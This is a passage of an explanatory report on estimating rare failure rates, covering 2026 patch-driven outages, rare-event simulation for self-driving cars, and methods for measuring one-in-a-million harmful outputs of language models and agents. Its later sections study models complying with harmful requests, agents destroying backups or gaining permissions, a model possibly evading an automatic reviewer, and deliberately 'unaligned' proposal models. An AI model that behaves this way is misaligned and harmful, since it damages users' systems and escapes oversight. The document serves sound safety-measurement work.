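Good's method and the rule of three both assume that future incidents will come from the same distribution as past ones. In November 2026 many organisations had reason to doubt this. AI tools were finding security flaws in widely used software, and technical teams were hurrying to patch the flaws before attackers could exploit them. Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors to help 3,000 of its own staff with the work. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams didn't always have time to test every update fully.

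Within about a week, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the outages were separate and "associated with maintenance and technical changes", not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack, according to ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026).

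The link to AI is clearest for the NSA. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Clayton said some systems, including at the NSA, had failed to restart after patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. The agency said only that its network went down during routine maintenance. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also connected botched patches to the bank outages, though JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Microsoft traced its outage in part to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI agents were not the cause. FAA officials said that workers replacing copper wire with fibre-optic cable had flooded an older system with data. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told ABC News that nobody had fully explained the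 outages.

Even if the rush to patch produced no new types of incident, it would make an agent's record misleading by making failed updates, one of the oldest types, more common. Suppose an agent mishandles 10% of failed updates and 1% of everything else. While failed updates make up 2% of incidents, its overall failure rate is about 1.2%. If they rise to 20%, the rate becomes 2.8%, even though the agent is as good as before. To recalculate the overall rate when the mix changes, an operator needs separate test results for each type of incident.

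The missing mass can change just as quickly. If patching doubled the number of incidents, and half of the additional ones were of new types, the 15% in the earlier example would become 32.5%. No one could have predicted this from the old record of 400 incidents, because those incidents happened before the rush began.

Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then decline as companies fix the underlying problems. If so, estimates based on November's incidents will also go out of date. Operators can use only recent incidents, but then they have fewer. At the invented company, 30 clean incidents from the past seven weeks describe current conditions better than 300 from the past 17 months, but they can only show that the failure rate is below about 10%.

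## Simulating rare crashes to test self-driving cars

A simulator can produce in days the rare cases that an operator might wait years to see. Developers of self-driving cars have taken this idea furthest, because they can record how people normally drive and rebuild that traffic around a simulated car. They use rare-event simulation, which estimates very small probabilities from thousands of runs instead of millions. The estimates depend on a model of how often each event in the surrounding traffic occurs. Software operators have no agreed model of this kind for incidents.

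### The price of plain repetition

The simplest method, Monte Carlo simulation, runs the simulator N times with random traffic and divides the number of crashes by N. If the true probability of a crash is p, the estimate has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which is the typical size of the mistake as a fraction of the right answer:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN)

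Estimating a crash rate with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 crashes. If one run in a million ends in a crash, the tester needs about 100 million runs. By the rule of three, three million runs without a crash would show that the rate is probably below one in a million, so measuring a rate takes far more runs than putting an upper bound on it.

A tester who stops early may learn almost nothing. *Safe Start* (2026) notes that plain sampling of a very rare event will probably give an estimate of exactly zero. After 100,000 runs in this example, the tester has a 90% chance of having seen no crash.

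Simulated driving also takes time. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) needed 936 hours on cloud servers to run about 3,500 laps of a simulated test track. At that pace, 100 million laps would take about 3,000 years.

### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes dangerous traffic common in the simulator, then corrects the result. Let x stand for everything random in one run, such as when each of the other drivers brakes or changes lane. P(x) is the probability of x in normal traffic, and I(x) is 1 if the car under test crashes and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of a crash is

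p = Σ I(x) × P(x)

The tester now picks another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous traffic is common. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ I(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × q(x)

The right-hand side is the average of I(x) × P(x)/q(x) when the simulator draws x from q. The tester can therefore run the dangerous traffic n times and calculate

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

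The ratio P/q is called the weight. A crash in a situation the tester made 1,000 times more common counts as a thousandth of a crash. The estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as q gives every situation that could lead to a crash some chance of occurring.

Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes only in a tenth of these cases, so its crash rate is one per million trips. The tester makes the cut-in happen on half of all simulated trips, so 5% of the runs end in a crash. Each crash is weighted by the cut-in's real probability divided by its simulated one, which is 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. Multiplying this by 5% gives one in a million, the true crash rate. Reducing the relative error to 10% takes 1,900 runs with this method, instead of 100 million.

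The ideal q would produce only crashes, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal p, so a single run would give the exact answer. But as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains, building the ideal q requires knowing p, the number the tester is trying to find. Practical algorithms approximate the ideal q from failures they have already found, so they need many examples.

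### How the estimate can be confidently wrong

Now suppose that the same car also hits cyclists who emerge from behind parked vans, on four trips in every million, which brings its true crash rate to five per million. The tester hasn't thought of these cyclists, so they appear in the simulation only as often as they would in normal traffic.

The chance that any of the 1,900 runs includes a cyclist crash is below 1%. Without one, the tester reports about one crash per million trips, with a relative error of 10%, when the true rate is five times higher. If a cyclist crash occurs, it can have a weight of about 2, which raises the estimate to more than one crash per 1,000 trips. The method is still right on average, but only because a few estimates that are 200 times too high balance many that are five times too low.

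*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this. Its example has one normally distributed random input, which causes a failure if it is either very high or very low. Suppose the input has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the system fails above 4 or below −3. A tester who knows only about the high failures and centres the sampling on 4 will get an estimate of about 0.00003. The true probability is 0.0014, which is 44 times as large. The tester would draw a value below −3 only about once in a trillion runs, and the spread of the results, which is the usual check on the estimate, would look excellent throughout.

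Arief and colleagues address this problem by making the estimate err on the high side. They train a classifier to draw a boundary around all the failures, even if the boundary also encloses some safe cases, and then estimate the probability of everything inside. The estimate is guaranteed not to be too low only if any situation more extreme than a failure is also a failure. Software bugs often break this condition, because a bug may appear at one distance between two cars and vanish when they are closer.

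### Reaching a crash in stages

Splitting leaves the other drivers' behaviour alone. It divides the route to a crash into stages and makes many copies of each journey that gets partway there. The stages might be ever smaller gaps between the car under test and the nearest vehicle, ending in a collision. With six stages, the probability of a crash is

p = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(stage 6, given stage 5)

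If each of these probabilities is 0.1, p is one in a million. The tester starts n journeys and saves the simulator's state whenever one reaches stage 1, as about a tenth will. The next n runs start from copies of the saved states, with fresh random traffic, and about a tenth of them reach stage 2. The tester repeats this for each later stage, up to the collision.

Each stage is a plain Monte Carlo estimate of a probability of 0.1, so with n runs per stage its squared relative error is (1 − 0.1)/(0.1 × n), or 9/n. If the stages are independent and the errors small, the squared errors of the six stages add up to about 54/n. For a relative error of 10%, 54/n must equal 0.01, so n is 5,400. The six stages take 32,400 runs in total, about 3,000 times fewer than plain repetition.

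*Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) notes that, for a given number of stages, the error is smallest when the stages are chosen to be equally probable. If five of the six stages had a probability of 0.5, the last would have a probability of about one in 31,000, and each stage would need more than three million runs.

Real simulations fall short of this ideal. Copies of the same journey tend to resemble each other, so they supply less information than independent runs. The stages must also be ones that a journey passes through before the failure. Just before a child runs out from between parked cars, the gap to the nearest moving vehicle may be wide, so a procedure that copies only journeys with small gaps will discard that one. Arief and colleagues warn that splitting, too, can underestimate a probability without any sign that the estimate is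 wrong.

### Traffic that attacks at the right moment

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues at the University of Michigan, *Nature*, 2023) applied importance sampling to whole stretches of road. Each simulated driver picks one of 33 actions every tenth of a second: a lane change left or right, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. Driving records supply P, the natural probability of each action, and q is its probability in the test. The weight of a run is the product of P/q over every choice that every driver makes. If the tester altered the probabilities for all of these choices, the weights would vary so much that a few runs would dominate the average.

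Feng and colleagues therefore let almost all the traffic behave naturally, which keeps most of the ratios at exactly 1. At critical moments, when a crash is possible within about a second, a neural network sets the probability that a selected driver makes a dangerous move. They train the network with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives. The reward function penalises crashes with large weights, because large weights make the estimate noisy.

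Nearly all driving is uneventful, so the network would learn nothing from most of the training data. Feng and colleagues cut out the uncritical moments and joined up the rest, hence the "dense" in the title. In their basic experiment, on 400 metres of two-lane highway, this removed 99.8% of the time steps.

They also found that provoking more crashes can make the estimate of the crash rate worse. When the network learned from traffic generated by its own latest version, crashes became more frequent but the estimate was too low. They corrected this by generating the training traffic with a fixed policy.

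To check that the final method was unbiased, they ran the same car model in both kinds of traffic. The crash counts below are calculated from their run counts and crash rates.

| | Natural traffic | Adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 234 million | 3.15 million |
| Crashes per million runs, before weighting | 0.158 | 3,210 |
| Crashes | about 37 | about 10,100 |

After weighting, the two crash rates agreed within the precision of the test, as did the mix of crash types and the speeds at impact. But with 37 crashes, the relative error is about 16%, and much larger for any single crash type, so the check could have missed a moderate bias in a rare type.

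Estimating the result to within 30% at 90% confidence took 91,000 runs with adversarial traffic and would take 190 million with natural traffic, about 2,100 times as many. The reduction was similar at a simulated German roundabout and about 940-fold on 25-kilometre trips. Adversarial traffic also gave an accurate estimate about 1,000 times faster for a second car model, which the network had not trained against.

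Feng and colleagues then drove a real Lincoln on two empty test tracks while its software reacted to simulated traffic. The estimates settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other. With natural traffic, they would have needed more than 20 million tests. They report a speed-up of about 100,000 times. Nobody could run 20 million tests on a track to check this, so the main evidence that the method is unbiased still comes from the simulations.

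"Unbiased" here means that the result agrees with the simulator's natural traffic, which may be wrong. The simulator varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, but it mostly left out four other layers of a driving scene that Feng and colleagues list, including weather and temporary changes to the road. A simulator that doesn't include unlit traffic lights gives a blackout a probability of zero, and weighting the results cannot correct this.

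### Matching the simulator to crash records

Recordings of ordinary driving contain few crashes, so a simulator built from them may get the crash rate wrong. To address this, Liu and colleagues, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (October 2026), give each simulated driver a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They then adjust the probability of each kind of human error and rerun the simulation until the mix of crashes resembles real crash statistics.

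The tuned traffic, with only human drivers, had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. The close match shows that the tuning worked, but it is weaker evidence that the simulator would predict crashes in another city, or among people who drive differently around a driverless car.

Liu and colleagues used this traffic to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, and estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. A system that crashes this often is easy to test, since even plain simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles. The test gave the software the true positions of all the other vehicles, so the estimate leaves out any crash that begins with the car failing to detect something.

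The 2023 results imply only one or two crashes per million tests for an older version of Autoware on the same urban track. The difference may come from the newer software, or from simulated drivers who now make mistakes. Either way, the figure applies only to the software version and traffic model tested.

The dynamic traffic also exposed problems the testers had not been looking for. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, the software tried to plan a new path and got stuck, a bug its developers have since fixed. At a junction, it stopped on a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would keep going, a limitation already listed in the developers' manual. Neither fault necessarily causes a crash, so a crash rate may not reflect them, although a fleet that stalls at junctions can block traffic across a city.

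### Searching for failures

To fix the roundabout bug, a developer needs an example of it but doesn't need to know how often it occurs. Search methods look for such examples directly. They can ignore how often situations occur in real driving, or use that information only to judge which failures are plausible.

In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of its position. When the noise was random, 2,000 runs produced no collisions. A reinforcement-learning program that chose the noise to cause a crash succeeded in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model, the kind of network that generates images, learned to produce noise that brought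 the vehicles close together, and caused nine collisions in 300 runs. The truck could not have braked in time in four of these, and Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not how often the truck crashes. By the rule of three, the 2,000 runs without a collision put the collision rate in this scenario below about 0.15%. That bound applies only to the simulated noise, which Warner and colleagues set to the maximum a sensor specification would allow, without measuring how much noise a real sensor produces. The most successful search also found the least varied collisions, and they required noise that was much less likely than the noise in the diffusion model's collisions.

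Tests that deliberately include many dangerous situations can rank driving systems in the wrong order if their results are treated as real-world failure rates. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises the Carla Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving software, for adding up failures in ordinary and critical tests without accounting for how often each kind of situation occurs in the real world. Suppose car A fails in 30% of dangerous situations and 0.01% of ordinary ones, while car B fails in 10% of dangerous situations and 0.1% of ordinary ones. In a test with equal numbers of dangerous and ordinary situations, A fails about three times as often as B. If one real situation in 10,000 is dangerous, B fails nearly eight times as often as A.

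Liu and colleagues keep the two purposes apart by running a separate competency test, modelled on a driving exam. For cut-ins, they took 11,701 recorded examples, sorted the possible situations by how hard the car would have to brake, and picked 36 cases with extra coverage of the dangerous ones. Autoware.Universe passed all 36. But it passed only six of the exam's 14 parts, and in one of the others it collided in 79% of cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a marked crossing. The 79% depends on which cases the researchers picked, so it shows that the software can't do the task reliably but not how often it would hit someone on the road.

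### Scenes that nobody has recorded

Feng and colleagues' traffic recombines things that drivers have been seen to do. Waymo (2026) has gone beyond its records with a world model, a neural network that generates an environment and updates it as the car moves. The Waymo World Model builds on Genie 3, which Google DeepMind trained on a very large collection of videos, and it produces both camera images and the distance readings of the car's laser sensors. (Google has since introduced a newer model, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model*.)

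Waymo's examples of simulated scenes include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it, an elephant, and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus rex. Engineers can create a scene by describing it in words, rearrange the road and the people and vehicles on it, or change what the car did in a recorded drive to see what would have happened. They can also turn ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what the car's own sensors would detect.

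An engineer can request a scene with an elephant without knowing how many miles a car drives between elephants, so P(x), the numerator of the importance sampling weight P(x)/q(x), is unknown. If the car handled 1,000 varied elephant scenes without a mistake, it would probably mishandle fewer than 0.3% of such scenes. This estimates p in the sum for expected harm, but not r, the yearly rate. The estimate also assumes that the generated elephants look real enough to the car's software, which is hard to check without laser readings from real elephants.

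A car may still fail in a type of scene that its developer has simulated. Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac in February. In May it recalled about 3,800 cars because some could not avoid standing water, and in June it recalled 3,871 because some might drive into closed construction zones on fast roads, according to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese trade column. Waymo's announcement of the world model gives no pass rates, so it is unclear whether the cars had failed simulated floods or had passed tests that were too easy. The column argues that familiar hazards keep combining with speed, traffic and temporary signs in ways that developers did not cover.

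Guiding generated scenes with records of actual crashes can keep them closer to reality. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes CrashSim, which retrieves past crashes that fit the current scene and uses them to steer the simulated road users from their first intentions to the collision. This helps with crashes that resemble recorded ones, but there are few records to retrieve for something as rare as an elephant on the road.

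### What carries over to software operations

Traffic is unusually easy to model because drivers in a city share the same roads and most of the same habits, and researchers can film thousands of them. Computer systems are harder to model because each company's are different and change every week, and many incidents, as in the Microsoft email data, are of types not in the records. Operators may know how often disks fail or certificates expire, but they can't simply multiply those rates to estimate how often failures happen together when the failures share a cause, as San Francisco's dark traffic lights did. Without an agreed P(x), nobody can weight the results of staged incidents to estimate a yearly failure rate.

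A language model agent assigns an explicit probability to each word it produces, so testers know P exactly for the agent's choices even when they don't know it for the incident. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the randomness in a language model's output, for events as rare as one in a billion.

Splitting could also work once the tester has chosen a specific incident. Suppose the worst outcome of a lost database is that the agent overwrites the last good backup. The stages might be a wrong diagnosis, a decision to restore from the wrong copy, and the overwriting itself. Suppose also that the agent has a 0.1 probability of reaching each stage from the one before. Testers can save a snapshot of the test system and the agent's conversation at each stage, then restart many copies from there. In the ideal case,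 three stages of 2,700 runs each would estimate the one-in-1,000 probability to within 10%, compared with about 100,000 runs from the beginning. But an agent could also destroy the backup while correctly clearing a full disk. The test would miss that route because it doesn't involve a wrong diagnosis, just as the importance sampler missed the cyclists.

Searching for failures is the easiest method to apply to operational agents, because it doesn't require knowing how often each kind of incident happens. A program could vary the timing of a fault, the wording of an alert or the order of log entries until the agent makes a damaging repair, and each failure it found would give the developers something specific to fix. But if the search finds 200 such failures and the team has time to fix only 20, the team has to judge which are most likely to happen.

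## Measuring one-in-a-million outputs of a language model

A team with 200 failures and time to fix 20 can rank them by how often the agent would repeat each one in the same situation. A language model usually picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, using probabilities it calculates, so an agent that gets the same alert and logs twice may act differently each time. If it makes a destructive repair once in a million attempts, there is a 99.9% chance that the repair won't appear in a thousand runs, and a 63% chance that it will appear at least once in a million.

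The elicitation probability is the probability that a given prompt makes a model produce a specified unwanted behaviour. For a prompt x, it is

p(x) = Σ I(y) × P(y | x)

The sum runs over every possible output y. I(y) is 1 if the output counts as a failure and 0 if it doesn't, and P(y | x) is the product of the probabilities of the output's tokens, each given the text before it. In the earlier sum for expected harm, the probability of mishandling an incident type is the average of p(x) over the versions of the incident the agent might meet.

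### Asking ten thousand times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without any tricks to get around the models' training. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B always chose the most probable token, each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests, so a test with one such answer per request would have rated them equally safe. When they answered every request 10,000 times with normal random sampling, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

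Developers still mostly count failures directly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study that found no cases of one kind of misconduct in 2,800 runs, and OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra, which says the model never tried to get around an automatic reviewer. By the rule of three, no failures in 2,800 runs means a rate below about one in 900. An agent that handles thousands of incidents could still fail several times at that rate.

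### Wu and Hilton's rare tokens

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) compared estimators on a simpler problem. The models always output their most probable token, so only the prompt was random. Wu and Hilton generated random prompts of a certain kind, such as strings of hexadecimal digits, and estimated how often the next token would be one particular rare token. The models had one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to find most of the tokens even once.

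*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* summarises work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) on estimating how likely a model is to produce a rare token. The most accurate methods were two importance samplers, which searched for prompts that produced the token and then reweighted them. Two other methods extrapolated from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally before choosing a token. The better of these split each activation into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, so a thousand prompts gave a million artificial activations. The estimate was the share of these that would produce the token. This method works only if the two parts vary independently.

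ARC remains interested in extrapolation because searching for a prompt that produces a given output can be hopeless. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its prompt, nobody could find a prompt that gave a chosen hash, but they could easily estimate the probability of that hash by treating the output as random.

A search that finds no example gives an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's measure of error is infinite at zero, so they first adjusted the estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that a real tester doesn't know the true probabilities. Their measure stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much more to penalize underestimating a risk than overestimating it. That choice can change which method scores best. They applied splitting to activations, and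 it beat the best earlier method on two of the three model sizes when both errors counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the pairing method could score best because it tends to overestimate.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling also works on the output of a single prompt. The tester samples from a proposal model, a modified copy of the original that produces the failure more often. The tester then weights each failure by P(y | x)/Q(y | x), the original model's probability of output y given prompt x divided by the proposal model's.

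Angell and colleagues report that their proposal models match direct counts with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. They tested for harmful answers on five models, and for flattery and invented facts on two. Their direct counts used 10,000 samples per prompt, so they can't confirm estimates below one in 10,000. The counts are imprecise even at that rate, because a single failure in 10,000 samples is consistent with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. Some reported estimates are much lower, including one of five in a trillion, but no direct count supports them.

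Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of its prompt. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective, the probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective rewording. An operational agent may be just as sensitive to the wording of an alert, so a forecast for real use has to combine estimates from many prompts.

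Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful, and its mistakes matter more as failures get rarer. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 and the true failure rate is one in a million, the measured rate will be about 101 in a million. Taking more samples will make this estimate more precise but won't correct the judge's error.

Yang and colleagues train their proposal model with a method they call iterative unalignment, which requires only a training signal related to the failure. If the failure were an agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the signal could reward the deletion command alone. Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure itself to build their proposal model, and these are hard to get if the failure is very rare.

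Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, which are tiny by current standards. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in a text of up to 50 tokens. For example, a token for "Sorceress" appears in about six in 100,000 of GPT-2's continuations of "Once upon a time". The true probability of such an event is easy to calculate, because the model assigns the token some probability at every step, even in texts where it never appears. Adding up those probabilities until the token appears or the text ends, and averaging the totals over many texts, gives the right answer on average. This let them check estimates as low as one in a billion against reference values with an error of about 1% for the rarest events.

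For 50-token texts and events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, sampling from a trained proposal model required about 1,100 samples to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling would need about 92 million. Even including the computation used to train the proposal model, the method needed about 950 times less computation than plain sampling. With only 128 samples, 95% of the estimates for events rarer than one in 10 million were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability.

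The advantage shrinks when a failure has several parts. When the target was three particular words in any order, with a probability of about four in a million, the method used only 11 times less compute than plain sampling. For a similar event with a probability of 0.7%, it used about 146 times more compute than plain sampling, because of the training. A tester should therefore begin with a few thousand ordinary runs and use a proposal model only if the failure doesn't appear.

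### Splitting a text as the model writes it

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use splitting, which samples only from the original model and requires no training. The model starts many texts in parallel and pauses at set points. At each pause, a program groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copies some texts in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many. Each text carries a weight, and the copying and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged.

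Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished texts with a weight of 0.001 each, and only ten look dangerous. The program replaces all 1,000 with 500 dangerous texts, which share a weight of 0.01, and 500 ordinary ones, which share the remaining 0.99. If five of the dangerous texts and none of the ordinary ones end in failure, the estimated probability of failure is 5 × 0.01/500, or one in 10,000. Plain sampling would need about 10,000 texts to find one failure.

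The estimate is right on average however the program groups the texts, but bad groupings make it very noisy. The main test estimated how often a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories produces a toxic one. A direct count of about a million stories gave a probability of 1.24 in 100,000. The best groupings used the model's activations early in the text and a toxicity score later on. With these, the average of 40 estimates was within 1% to 4% of the directly counted probability.

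That agreement is closer than the data can support. The direct count contained only about 13 toxic stories, so its relative error is about 28%. The individual estimates, each based on 14,336 samples, typically had errors larger than the probability they were estimating. The best groupings were only about twice as efficient as plain sampling, and random groups and groups based on the toxicity score alone were less efficient than it.

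Liu, Didier and colleagues also compared their splitting method with Angell and colleagues' method on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. For one request about illegal goods, the direct count gave a failure rate of 0.25%. Over five trials each, splitting gave an average of 0.31% and Angell and colleagues' method an average of 0.57%. This is some evidence that splitting works on a larger model, but a failure that occurs one time in 400 is not very rare.

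*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that cuts a finished text at some point, has the model write a new ending, and keeps or rejects the result in a way that makes unusual texts common. The paper uses this method to study how often a story-writing model produces text that is very hard to read. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own rare tokens, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000.

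### Following a line down to the rare rate

Suppose a tester can mix a model with a less safe version of it in any proportion. One mixture fails 10% of the time, a safer one 1% and a still safer one 0.1%. If the proportion changes by the same amount each time and the pattern continues, the next mixture fails 0.01% of the time, and the tester can estimate that rate without seeing that mixture fail.

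In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) applied this idea to Qwen 3 4B. They took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times out of 100 and tried to identify the ones it would obey at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method sorted the requests as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many runs. The 30× figure therefore measures how well the method ranks requests, not how accurate its probabilities are. They also report that their method beat importance sampling, but they used the less safe model directly as the proposal, whereas Angell and colleagues tune theirs to reduce the error.

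Reichherzer and colleagues did measure the error in the probabilities. They studied Qwen3-8B on coding tasks where the failure was insecure code, such as a password check whose running time could leak the password. They needed only one batch of 1,024 graded runs from a less safe mixture to draw the line, because the token probabilities of the failures in that batch show how fast the failure rate changes from one mixture to the next. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly counted rates, which were as low as a few in 100,000.

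The line may not stay straight. In Reichherzer and colleagues' first example, a line fitted by hand came within a factor of about 2.5 of the direct counts, which they attribute partly to luck.

| Method | Samples from | Needs | Reported saving over plain sampling | Rarest probability checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | A less safe copy of the model | Model weights, examples of the failure | 10 to 20 times fewer samples | 1 in 10,000 |
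| Yang and colleagues | A retrained copy | Model weights, a related training signal | Over 800 times less computing, for events below 1 in 10 million | About 1 in a billion, for single tokens |
| Liu, Didier and colleagues | The original model | Activations, a score for unfinished texts | About 2 times fewer samples | About 1 in 80,000 |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Several mixtures with a less safe model | Token probabilities of both models | Up to 30 times fewer runs, for ranking prompts | None (ranking only) |
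| Reichherzer and colleagues | One mixture of two versions | Token probabilities of both versions | About 1,000 graded runs instead of up to hundreds of thousands | A few in 100,000 |

Reductions in compute measured at different event probabilities are not comparable, because plain sampling needs more compute as the event gets rarer. A method that cuts compute by a factor of 20 for a one-in-10,000 event might cut it by far more for a one-in-a-billion event, or fail completely.

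### When the samples contain the wrong failures

A proposal model can fail half the time and still give a useless estimate. Suppose an agent destroys its last good backup in 100 of every million runs, 99 times by overwriting it with old data and once by deleting it. The proposal model deletes the backup in half of its runs but overwrites it in only one run in a million.

A tester who samples 1,000 runs from this model will see about 500 destroyed backups, almost certainly all from deletions. Each deletion has a weight of 0.000001/0.5, so the estimate is one in a million, which is 100 times too low. If one of the runs is a restore, its weight is 99, and the estimate rises to about one in ten.

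This is under-coverage: the proposal model gives too little probability to some of the ways in which the original model fails. Yang and colleagues separate its effect from that of having too few failures. With N samples, the squared relative error is

(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal model's runs that fail, and D measures how much its mix of failures differs from the original model's, with zero meaning the mixes are identical. In the backup example r is about 0.5, so the first term is about 1, but D is about 490,000. The relative error with 1,000 runs is therefore about 31, which is worse than the error of about 3 from plain sampling of the original model.

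Effective sample size, the usual warning sign, doesn't help here. It falls when a few large weights dominate the estimate, but in the backup example all 500 weights are equal, so it is 500, the best possible value. Yang and colleagues warn that the weights a tester has seen can't rule out failures the tester hasn't seen.

Reichherzer and colleagues observed the same problem in practice. They reweighted the failures in their batch as well as extrapolating from them, and checked how many of the failing programs from the direct count also appeared in the batch. These are four of their 12 results for longer pieces of code:

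| Rate by direct count | Share of failures that also appeared in the batch | Extrapolated estimate ÷ direct count | Reweighted estimate ÷ direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 8 in 100,000 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 9 in 100,000 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 19 in 100,000 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, reweighting gave an estimate 77 times too low, and the top of its 95% interval was only 2% of the directly counted rate. Extrapolation did much better there, but its estimate was eight times too low in the second row. Reweighting was more accurate where the batch contained nearly all the kinds of failure. A tester can't tell in advance which case applies, because measuring the overlap requires the compute-intensive direct count, but a large gap between the two estimates is a reason to distrust both.

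### From one answer to a long repair

An agent repairing a database produces many outputs, and the system responds to each one. The probability of a whole run is

P(run) = Π P(action | history) × Π P(response | history)

The first product covers the agent's choices, and the second covers its tools' responses, such as log entries, error messages and delays. The tester usually doesn't know the probabilities of these responses. But if the original and modified agents run on the same test system, the probabilities are the same for both and cancel when the tester calculates the weight. Angell and colleagues gave a formula of this kind for conversations, with a simulated user in place of the tools, but did not test it.

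The result then applies to the agent and the test system together, so it excludes any failure triggered by an event the test system never produces, such as a database timeout.

Every run must also start from the same state, so the tester needs a system that can be reset thousands of times. If a run takes 14 minutes, 100 copies of the test system could complete 1,100 runs in under three hours, but they would need about 24 years to complete 92 million. For splitting, the snapshots must capture any commands still running. This is feasible for a small test application, but not for a live service that depends on other companies' systems.

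Long runs also make the weights less stable. Suppose the modified agent's probability for each token is typically 10% higher or lower than the original's, at random. The weights then typically vary by a factor of about two over 50 tokens, and by a factor of more than a million over the 20,000 tokens an agent can easily produce while reading logs and planning a repair. A tester could limit this by using the modified agent only for a few critical decisions, as Feng and colleagues did with their simulated drivers, but would have to know which decisions are critical.

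The tester must also define the failure before sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues tested the effect of changing the definition afterwards. They reused their old samples but lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which made failures between six and seven times as common. The two methods that had targeted the original failure, including Angell and colleagues', gave estimates about 60% too low because they had rarely sampled the milder cases. The splitting estimates differed from the direct count by 1% to 14%. An operator who looks for deleted backups and later worries about disabled alarms would face the same problem when reusing the old samples.

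Most of these methods also need token probabilities, which an operator who rents a model may not have. Reichherzer and colleagues note that developers have them, as does anyone testing a model with published weights. Operators without them can only sample directly or ask the developer to run the test.

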